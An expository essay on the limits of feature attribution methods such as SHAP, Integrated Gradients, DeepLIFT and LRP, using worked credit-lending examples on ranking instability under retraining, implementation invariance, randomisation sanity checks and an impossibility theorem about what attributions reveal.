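They show that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the set rank some pair of features in opposite orders. Models A and B are enough to prove this. A complete ranking must put either income or tax first, and stability requires the same order for both models. If income comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to B, whose attributions put tax first. If tax comes first, it is unfaithful to A. The researchers checked the proof and about 300 related results in the proof assistant Lean.

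If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their columns before they enter a model that relies more on the first gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A training procedure with no built-in preference for either feature should produce the two kinds of model equally often, so retraining would reverse the features' ranking half the time.

The theorem correctly rules out a single description of models that differ, but no one should expect one ranking to be true of both A and B. Caraker and colleagues describe faithfulness as a goal for explaining one model and stability as a goal for explaining a whole class of models, and they write that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model. A lender that keeps the same model gets the same ranking every time, but it can get a different one when it retrains.

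### How often retraining changes the order

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. Each tree used a random 80% of the rows and features, so the seed did affect these models. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

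The survey classed 68% of datasets as unstable, but one reversal between two minor features was enough for a dataset to count. It did not measure how often the most important feature changed, although its introduction describes the 68% that way. Datasets with more features have more chances for a reversal, which probably explains part of why 93% of datasets with at least 20 features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

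The researchers call 68% a conservative figure because 20 models often miss a pair that reverses 10% of the time. But their calculations also show that a pair reversing only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they behaved independently, it would count as unstable about nine times out of ten.

Highly correlated features switch order between models mainly when their average importance is also similar. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average importance (0.94 and 0.90), and their order differed in 48% of pairs of models. Two other measurements, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, switched order in only 2% of pairs. A change in rank may therefore reflect a small change in the model.

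The lending examples are mixed:

| Data | What retraining did |
|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Job and telephone ownership swapped places in 40% of comparisons; neither is among the four features that rank highest on average |
| Simulated borrowers | Income and debt-to-income ratio, with a correlation of 0.99, swapped places in 8% |
| Simulated refusals | 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used |
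| Lending Club, 32,581 loans | No reversals among the correlated pairs |

The 8% is well below the even chance that the paper's introduction suggests for income and debt-to-income ratio. The 43% is more worrying because it concerns the first reason in the letter. That simulation gave each applicant five correlated kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity), and the most common change was between salary and bonus. A lender with a single reason code for income would send many of those applicants the same letter whichever model it used.

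In the Lending Club data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, so their order never changed. This is probably the same dataset on which Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME ranked features so differently, since it has exactly as many loans. If so, the ranking on these loans depended on the explanation method but not, at least for the correlated features, on the seed.

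### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results across models. Features whose top rankings alternate from model to model end up roughly tied. The lender keeps using its original model for decisions and changes only the explanation.

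The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. For a reversal rate of 5%, it is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. For the tumour's perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models. The researchers report that the reversal rate for this pair was 45% with one model, 30% with averages of 25, and zero with averages of 50. But they had trained only 50 models, so there was just one average of 50 to take, and it could hardly disagree with itself.

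An average across models can be stable and still fail to describe the model that made the decision. For the refused applicant, SHAP gives income −40 and tax 0 under model A, and income 0 and tax −40 under model B, so the average absolute value is 20 for each feature. A lender that used model B and reported this average would be naming income, which its model does not use. The researchers suggest telling such an applicant that the two features are "jointly the primary risk factors", and they call this disclosure compliant. If a rule requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, the disclosure complies only if the lender's own model uses both.

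They argue that the average is never unfaithful, because a tie doesn't rank the features. But a tie is also a claim about the model. Their suggested reply to a regulator is that the features are statistically indistinguishable in their contribution to the model, which is false of both A and B. For debugging the deployed model, they recommend showing that single model's SHAP values with a warning about instability. The same approach seems right for a refusal letter, which also concerns one model.

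The average explanation would be accurate if the lender also averaged the models. The mean of A and B is income + 2.5 × tax. SHAP gives that model −20 for income and −20 for tax, which is the average of the separate explanations, and both features affect the score. This holds for any number of models, because an averaged model's Shapley values are the average of those of the individual models. However, the lender would have to run all 25 models, and its decisions may change.

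*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a warning score instead. For each case, the score averages the rank correlations among several models that agree on the label. When it was above 0.7, another model agreed with the explanation 89% of the time, versus 34% when it was below 0.5. The paper suggests sending low-scoring cases to a human reviewer. A lender could use the score to judge whether its reasons are likely to survive retraining, but not whether they are right, because a correct citation of tax for model B would get a low score if all the other candidate models relied on income.

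Unlike those who seek consensus, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that an explanation should change when the model's way of deciding changes, even if its predictions don't, so that people can use explanations to choose between models. This is the better principle for judging a stated reason. However, they also hold that explanations should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs, and the two principles conflict for A and B because only unrealistic inputs distinguish the two models. Their test, AXE, scores an explanation by how well the cited features predict the model's outputs across real records, so an explanation that cited income for model B would get a perfect score.

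### A false explanation or an arbitrary model

The refused applicant could complain that a letter citing income is false because the lender's model used tax. Better explanation software might answer that complaint. It would not help if she accepted that the model used income but objected that the lender might just as easily have ended up with one that used tax. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set".

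Caraker and colleagues imagine an audit of a lender's model in which SHAP ranks postcode, which can stand in for race, as the third most important feature. After retraining, it might rank eighth. They conclude that the audit's result depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on postcode. But the seed may have changed that reliance. If the first model relies heavily on postcode and the second does not, both audits are right, and an auditor of the lender's current model needs the result for that model.

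Most of the evidence on retraining supports the complaint about arbitrariness. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks separately on the tumour data and explained their predictions with the sampling version of SHAP. Across the networks, 87% of feature pairs had unstable rankings. When they kept one network and changed only SHAP's random background sample, 11% of pairs were unstable, and a larger sample reduced this to 4%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between the networks rather than random error in the explanation method.

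Models that cite different features for the same prediction can behave differently outside the original data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studies policies, which are models that choose a series of actions. A formal check confirmed that the policies behaved identically in their original environment, though their feature attributions differed. When conditions changed, their behaviour diverged, which shows that they were different functions. The attributions could therefore have reflected a real difference between the policies, though this doesn't show that each attribution was correct.

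The best evidence for the complaint that explanations can be false comes from Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb's *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which tests whether explanations match how each model responds to changed inputs. They trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine, all based on trees. Since no linear model qualified, a comparison between trees and logistic regression may often involve models that a stricter standard of accuracy would exclude.

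SHAP did fairly well on the easiest test. Changing its top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than changing its lowest-ranked one in 94% of cases for houses and 74% for wine. A harder test covered the 10% to 12% of comparisons in which two models had different top features. Each model should be especially sensitive to the feature cited for it, but with SHAP this failed 76% of the time for houses and 66% for wine, close to the result for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explanation method.

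The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because SHAP does not measure sensitivity. For example, if a model computes *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and a person is 4 above the average on the first feature and 1 above on the second, SHAP correctly gives 4 to *x*₁ and 3 to *x*₂. This makes *x*₁ the top feature, but adding 1 to *x*₁ raises the output by only 1, while adding 1 to *x*₂ raises it by 3. An exact attribution can therefore fail the test. The experiment also used only 50 test cases per dataset, and shifting one of several correlated features creates unrealistic inputs. Still, the failures are a good reason not to assume that when the top feature changes, the feature the model responds to most has changed too.

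Agreement between explanations can also mislead. LIME gave the models different top features in only 3% of comparisons for houses and fewer than 1% for wine. Spieker and colleagues point out that this could mean that one feature dominates, or that LIME hides differences between the models. A lender that chose LIME because its explanations stayed the same after retraining might therefore be choosing a method that hides changes in the model.

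The complaint about arbitrariness is strongest when models of similar accuracy reach different decisions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, the five models made different predictions in about a third of test cases, which the study excluded because it was comparing reasons for the same prediction. A rejected applicant in that third could object to the decision as well as the wording of her letter, since another model of similar accuracy would have approved her.

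## Models that compute the same function by different steps

An auditor can tell models A and B apart by scoring an invented applicant, but no applicant, real or invented, will do the same for models A and C. Model C doubles income by multiplying it by 0.4 and then by 5, so it differs from model A only in its steps. A short argument suggests that feature attributions can't tell them apart either:

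1. An attribution depends only on the model's function, the case and the reference point.
2. Models A and C have the same function.
3. So for the same applicant and reference point, A and C get the same attribution.
4. Model C calculates an intermediate value that equals every real applicant's tax bill, and model A does not.
5. So the attribution can't show whether a model calculates that value.

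For the refused applicant, models A and C have the same gradient, (2, 0), and the same interventional SHAP values, −40 for income and 0 for tax. These numbers rule out model B only because B computes a different function.

The only premise open to dispute is the first, that two models computing the same function get the same explanation. It holds for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and for LIME if it uses the same made-up cases for both models. The gradient depends only on the function, even though software normally calculates it by working backwards through a network's layers. *On Gradient-Like Explanation Under a Black-Box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) describes a method that gets similar results without access to the network's internals. The method runs the network on many randomly altered inputs, estimates gradients from the outputs, and combines them along a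 path from a reference point, much as Integrated Gradients does. Anyone who can query the model often enough can therefore obtain the information in the gradient.

More detailed explanations have the same limit if they depend only on the function. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) score pairs of features as well as single ones. Their example is a network with two on/off features whose output is high when exactly one is on. With both off as the reference point, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when both features are on as when both are off. The pair scores differ between these cases because they reflect how two active features cancel each other out. Pair scores therefore reveal more about the function, but they cannot distinguish models A and C, which compute the same function.

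### Why some researchers want attributions to ignore the steps

Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to ignore how a network computes its function. Under this requirement, which they call implementation invariance, two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions. They give two reasons. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network is built. Second, a network often has more adjustable numbers than its function needs, so training can settle by chance on different numbers for the same function, and they think it undesirable for attributions to change as a result.

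A lender has good reason to give the same explanations for models that compute the same function. Suppose it retrains its model, and the new version computes the same function with different internal parameters. Every applicant keeps her score, and any correction to her record would have the same effect as before. If the letter explaining a decision to an applicant now gave a different main reason, she would learn nothing from the change about what the lender does with her data.

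Sundararajan and colleagues do not present their method as an account of the network's steps, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list implementation invariance among the standard axioms, but they treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. Someone who wants to know about the computation could give up implementation invariance, as two well-known methods already do.

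### Methods that read a network's layers

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT. The method runs a network on the input being explained and on a reference input, and records the value of every internal unit both times. It then works backwards from the output, assigning each step a multiplier. If a step multiplies its input by a weight, the multiplier is that weight. If a step applies a nonlinear function, the multiplier is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. To get a feature's attribution, DeepLIFT multiplies the feature's difference from the reference by all the multipliers along each path to the output, then adds up the results.

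This does not help with model C. Its multipliers, 0.4 and 5, multiply to 2, and the refused applicant's income is 20 below average, so income gets −40, as in model A. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT* software documentation also describes an option to score an inner layer instead of the inputs. Model C's intermediate value would then get (12 − 20) × 5 = −40. But that score is for an internal part of the model rather than a feature, and it does not identify the value as an estimate of tax.

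Networks with cut-offs are different. The usual cut-off unit, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks in an appendix:

*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂)).

The two networks subtract 1 at different steps but compute the same function. If *x*₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If *x*₁ is less than 1, the total inside the outer ReLU can't be positive in either network, so both output 0.

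At the input (3, 1), *f* and *g* both output 1, and at the reference point (0, 0), both output 0. In *f*, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves both features' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In *g*, *x*₁ passes through an earlier ReLU, whose input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises only from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT therefore reduces *x*₁'s contribution by a third, from 3 to 2. *x*₂ does not pass through that ReLU, so its contribution stays at −1.

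| Method | *f*: *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *g*: *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The last row is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also works backwards but divides each unit's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. The appendix reports that LRP distinguishes *f* from *g* too, but this must depend on the version of LRP. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that LRP's basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input when a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs. The gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1) for both networks, so the basic rule gives both the same attributions there.

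The results of other LRP rules do depend on the order of steps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. For *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, the rule gives the three features credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the network calculates (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it calculates *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃). The paper also reports differences in a small network trained on handwritten digits when only the grouping of its matrix multiplications changed.

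### Whether the differences describe the computation

DeepLIFT and LRP attributions do carry some trace of the steps a network takes. DeepLIFT gives *x*₁ more credit in *g* because of where the cut-off happens, and the LRP rule gives most credit to whichever feature the network multiplies last. The first premise of the argument is therefore false of these methods.

The trace is of little use to a reader, though. DeepLIFT also returns 2 and −1 at (3, 1) for the network ⅔*x*₁ − *x*₂, which has no cut-off and computes a different function. A reader therefore can't tell from the attributions alone which network produced them, and could find the cut-off without them by inspecting the network. The attributions 6, 6 and 12 are also easy to misread as showing that *x*₃ mattered twice as much as the others. The 12 reflects a position in the calculation and not a greater effect, because setting any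 one of the three features to 0 removes the whole output of 24.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses image networks in which some regions of the picture cannot affect the output. It adds units that take input from those regions but whose effects cancel in the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. However, an LRP rule that divides credit only among positive contributions then assigns nearly all the credit to the irrelevant regions.

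A lender could do the same to a credit model, for example by rewriting model A as 2 × income + 1,000 × tax − 1,000 × tax. For the refused applicant, the positive contributions are 60 from income and 12,000 from tax, so the rule gives tax over 99% of the attribution. This reflects a real step in the arithmetic, but tax cancels out and doesn't affect the score, so a letter citing it as a reason for the refusal would be wrong. A lender could do this deliberately to choose its stated reasons without changing anyone's score.

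The researchers who develop these methods mostly don't claim to describe a model's computation. Shrikumar et al. write that DeepLIFT "can be thought of as a fast approximation" of Shapley values. As an approximation of those values, DeepLIFT is exact for *f* and wrong for *g*. You et al. judge LRP by how well it matches the effect of removing each feature, which depends only on the function. On a language model that classified film reviews, a version of LRP that skips part of the network's attention calculation matched this effect better than one that passes credit through it, even though the second version follows more of the model's steps.

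Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, concede that the structure of a network affects LRP by design, so they rewrite the network before explaining it. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which after training only multiply by and add fixed numbers. Pahde and colleagues merge each of these layers into a neighbouring layer, much as model C's 0.4 and 5 could be merged into model A's 2. They report that this generally improves explanations, though the size of the improvement depends on how quality is measured. Rewriting the network makes sense only if the difference between the two versions is a nuisance. That view seems right for the methods considered here, because their attributions are sensitive to the computation but do not describe it.

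### Tests that scramble a network's weights

A method could also fail in the opposite direction, by responding too little to the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are attributions that highlight the pixels in an image that counted most. Some look convincing only because they trace the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without a trained network. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively across layers, and compares the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

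Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative signals as it works backwards through the ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues used network *f* to show a separate fault: the method assigns *x*₂ an attribution of zero for every input, even though raising *x*₂ can lower the output.

Passing the test is weak evidence about the computation, because replacing a model's weights with random ones normally changes the function as well as the steps. A method that depends only on the function can therefore pass, and Janizek and colleagues report that theirs does. Adebayo and colleagues want explanations to be sensitive to a model's parameters. Taken literally, this requirement conflicts with implementation invariance. If a developer changed model C's multipliers from 0.4 and 5 to 0.5 and 4, the model's scores would stay the same, so an invariant method should return the same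 explanation. The conflict doesn't arise in their own illustration, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, because any change to those weights changes the function.

Later work disputed even the more modest reading, that the test shows whether an explanation depends on the model:

- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the researcher randomises the weights. It suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change partly because of noise.
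- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as did the plain gradient.
- *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that an explanation can score well by containing random noise, since noise never looks the same twice. It also shows that randomising from the output downwards leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a low-noise explanation ought to keep some of its original shape.

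Given these objections, failing the randomisation test is a reason to investigate a method, but passing it shows rather little. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity doesn't support that claim, because maps of pure noise would produce it too.

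### The same problem in the study of minds

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they can observe people's answers more easily than the steps that produce them. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) recounts that David Marr divided theories of cognition into three levels. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, the computational level describes which outputs go with which inputs, and the algorithmic level describes the procedure for getting from input to output. The third level concerns the physical machinery. Despite the name "computational", that level corresponds to a model's rule, while the model's steps belong to the algorithmic level. Models A and C are therefore the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

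Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input–output performance. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, an archived university discussion, explains that strongly equivalent systems must also match in their internal states at the level of the program, though not in their hardware. Models A and C are weakly but not strongly equivalent, and an attribution that depends only on the function can show at most that two models are weakly equivalent.

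Evidence for strong equivalence has to come from elsewhere, and *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (Dawson, 2022) lists three kinds: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Someone who couldn't open models A and C could still get the first two. Model C performs two multiplications, so it may take slightly longer. It also makes rounding errors, because computers usually can't store 0.4 exactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, model C gives an income of 3 a score of 6.000000000000001, while model A gives exactly 6. Nobody would notice this difference in a lending decision, but it comes from the extra step, and treating A and C as one function means ignoring it.

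Running time is evidence of which procedure a model uses only if we make assumptions about the hardware. A slow model might be running a slower procedure, or a faster one on a slower computer. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that people's processing times and verbal reports can't distinguish between models of cognition unless the models' states correspond systematically to brain states. It concludes that psychologists must study the procedures and the brain together. The equivalent for software is to examine the intermediate states directly.

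Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the steps a system uses to produce its behaviour sometimes matter. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. He holds that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

Block's main example is a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. The conversation has a time limit, so only finitely many conversations are possible, and the programmers have stored every sensible one in advance. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it clearly has no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers. Building it would be impractical,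 but his argument depends only on its being possible in principle. A critic can reply that something in the machine's conversation would give it away, in which case its behaviour would be enough to show that it lacks intelligence.

If incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 500, a lookup table of 501 scores can match model A on every input the lender allows. The table doesn't double anything, and each entry is independent of the rest. An attribution calculated from those inputs would be the same for both.

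Block thinks some internal differences don't matter. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but process information differently, as if their designers had made different engineering choices. One design might reason directly in English, while another might first translate English into a logical language. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny the Martians intelligence because of such differences. Models A and C seem closer to this case than to the lookup machine. Model C's detour through 0.4 looks like an engineering choice, and it is hard to see why an applicant should object to it.

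### When the function is all that matters

The opposing view is that internal processing matters only to the extent that it affects what a system does or would do. Block attributes a view like this to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot with the essential behaviour of a language speaker would have as good a claim as a human to implicit knowledge of the language. Philosophers of mind usually use the word "functionalism" for a different theory, that mental states consist in their causal roles. That theory takes account of the states between input and output, so it need not treat A and C as alike.

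The refused applicant can learn most of what she wants to know from the function alone. Whether the lender runs A or C, low income is a true reason for her refusal, tax plays no part, and an income of 40 would have been enough for approval. Any difference in how the model treats men and women would also be the same in A and C. Neither US rules nor the EU's Court of Justice requires a lender to describe every step inside its scoring model. An explanation that distinguished A from C would give her no new grounds for complaint.

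US rules can require two lenders that compute the same function to give different reasons for the same decision, if one checks for bankruptcy before scoring and the other checks afterwards. Attributions calculated from the final decision would be identical for both, so at least one lender would need to know more than the attributions to give the applicant the correct reasons.

A ban on inferring a sensitive trait would be another exception. Suppose one model scores applicants directly from their postcodes, while another first estimates each applicant's ethnicity from the postcode and then scores the estimate. Even if both models always gave the same scores, only the second would break the ban, and an explanation that attributed the scores to postcode would not reveal the breach.

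The steps also matter to whoever maintains the model. If the country raised its tax rate to 45%, a developer who interpreted model C's 0.4 as the tax rate might update it to 0.45. An applicant with an income of 36 would then score 36 × 0.45 × 5 = 81 and get her loan. Model A contains no such number, so its developer would have nothing to update, and the applicant's score would stay at 72, too low for the loan.

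## What an attribution tells us about how the model would behave

Models A and C would respond in the same way to any change an applicant made, so it matters little to her if an explanation can't be used to distinguish them. But attributions can also be identical for models that would respond very differently to the same change.

Take three rules that use two yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first outputs 1 only if both features are 1, the second outputs 1 if either is, and the third outputs their average. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the results for the input (1, 1) are:

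| Rule | Output | Shapley values | Output if one feature changes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Average | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ |

If the rule requires both features, the one the method switches on second gets all the credit, and if either suffices, the first one does. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½ under both rules. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike would give the same result, because the two attributions must be equal and add up to 1.

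Suppose the features are a missed payment and a card over its limit, and the lender refuses anyone with an output of 1. An applicant with both problems has to fix both if either suffices for refusal, but only one under the other two rules. She can't tell from a letter that gives the two problems equal weight whether she has to fix one or both. The software had to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1) to calculate the Shapley values, and those outputs would have shown her the answer, but averaging removed the difference between the rules.

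### What a user can infer from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. They imagine a user who has the attributions for one case and wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by up to some distance δ. The user has two hypotheses, for example that raising income raises the score (the null hypothesis) and that raising it lowers the score (the alternative). A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns *h*, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good a test is:

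specificity = the lowest value of 1 − *h* among models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of *h* among models for which the alternative is true.

A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing at any other rate also gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear attribution method and every test,

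specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No way of reading the attributions therefore comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier discussion of sums of models. When a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP are complete and linear in this sense. The gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but do not prove one.

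The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the reference population, or the reference point if there is only one, lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the models the lender might be running, as far as the user knows, include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this assumption, but linear models do not.

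### Why the bound holds

The refused applicant earns 30 and wants to know what would happen at incomes between 20 and 40. The reference point is someone who earns 50 and pays 20 in tax. Model A's score is 2 × income. A new model, D, also ignores tax, and its score is 120 − 2 × income up to an income of 40 and 6 × income − 200 above that.

| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
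| Model D's score | 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both models score the applicant at 60 and the reference point at 100. Since neither uses tax, a complete and linear method must attribute −40 to income in both, and the letter would cite low income. Under model A, a raise to 40 would get her the loan, but under model D the same raise would lower her score by another 20 points, and she would have passed with an income of 20.

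Models A and D have the same attributions, so any test based on those attributions rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, *r*, for both. The null hypothesis is true of A, so specificity is at most 1 − *r*. The alternative is true of D, so sensitivity is at most *r*. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

The full proof shows that such a pair always exists. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour inside the range, then adjust the slope of a straight line outside it until the average output over the reference population produces the attribution they want. For example, a model could match A up to an income of 40 and then lose 2 points per thousand, so that it gives a score of 60 at an income of 50. Income's attribution is then 60 − 60 = 0, even though a raise would help this applicant as much as under model A. None of these models has interactions between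 features, so this problem is separate from the one in the three rules.

The theorem covers the practical questions of which way a person should move a feature to improve the outcome (known as recourse) and whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero does not support that conclusion by itself.

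Later papers sometimes confuse Bilodeau's theorem with a different result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is closer to what Caraker and colleagues proved about rankings. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the requirements in Bilodeau's theorem, and the theorem limits what users can conclude from the attributions these methods produce.

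### From the worst case to trained networks

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a test that was right about 99% of the models lenders use could still score zero on both. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues add two kinds of evidence on that question.

The first is a family of simple models with one feature, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *n* is fixed at 2 or more and *a* is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. If the average of *x*ⁿ over the reference population is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope at *x* = 1 differ in sign for at least a quarter of the models.

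For example, let *n* be 2, and let half the reference population have *x* = 0.8 and the other half have *x* = −0.8. The attribution is then 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. If *a* is 1, the attribution is −0.64, but increasing *x* raises the output. The signs differ whenever *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

The proof also requires the reference values to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition. If everyone in the reference population has *x* = 0.8, the average of *x*² is still 0.64, but the signs differ for only about 2% of the models. So the choice of reference matters a great deal even in this family.

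The second kind of evidence comes from trained neural networks. The researchers used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

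The recourse task was to determine whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether moving the feature changed the output by an unusually large amount, meaning more than 80% of comparable changes did. The tests compared the attribution, or its absolute value in the spurious-feature task, with a threshold, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds.

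SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, which makes sense because both tasks concern small changes and these methods look only at nearby inputs. On image data, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, so the slope at one point is a better guide to the model's behavior nearby.

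The recourse test probably underestimated SHAP. It treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This inference fails even for model A, where the refused applicant's income gets an attribution of −40 because she earns less than the reference, although a higher income would raise the output. Dividing −40 by the difference in income, −20, gives the correct slope of 2, but the test did not include this step.

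This may also explain why Integrated Gradients usually did better when the reference point was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so a positive attribution then means that the output rose, on average, as the feature increased. Some of the poor results may come from how the researchers read the attributions. But they cite published work that uses the same reading, and the theorem covers every possible reading, including the corrected one.

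### Attributions combined with other knowledge

A user who knows more about the model can sometimes infer more from an attribution. If she knows that the model is linear, she can divide the attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value to get the exact effect of a one-unit change in the feature, unless that difference is zero.

Knowing that a model is monotonic helps less. A lender might require that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) shows that, for such models, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single reference point give attributions with the expected sign. But the user already knew the direction from the requirement, so the attribution adds only a size, which can also be misleading. One example in the paper uses the model *x*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) with the reference point (0,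 0). When *x*₁ rises from 1 to 3 and *x*₂ stays at 1, the output rises from ½ to ¾, but the Integrated Gradients attribution for *x*₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The Shapley value for *x*₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

The lender can also choose the reference point to fit the question. If the applicant wants to know about a raise to 40, the lender can compare her with someone who earns 40 and pays the same tax. Income then gets −20 under model A and +20 under model D, so the attributions distinguish the two models. The theorem does not rule this out because the reference point is now inside the range she asked about. However, each of these attributions is the difference between two of the model's outputs, so the lender could have reported the score at 40 instead.

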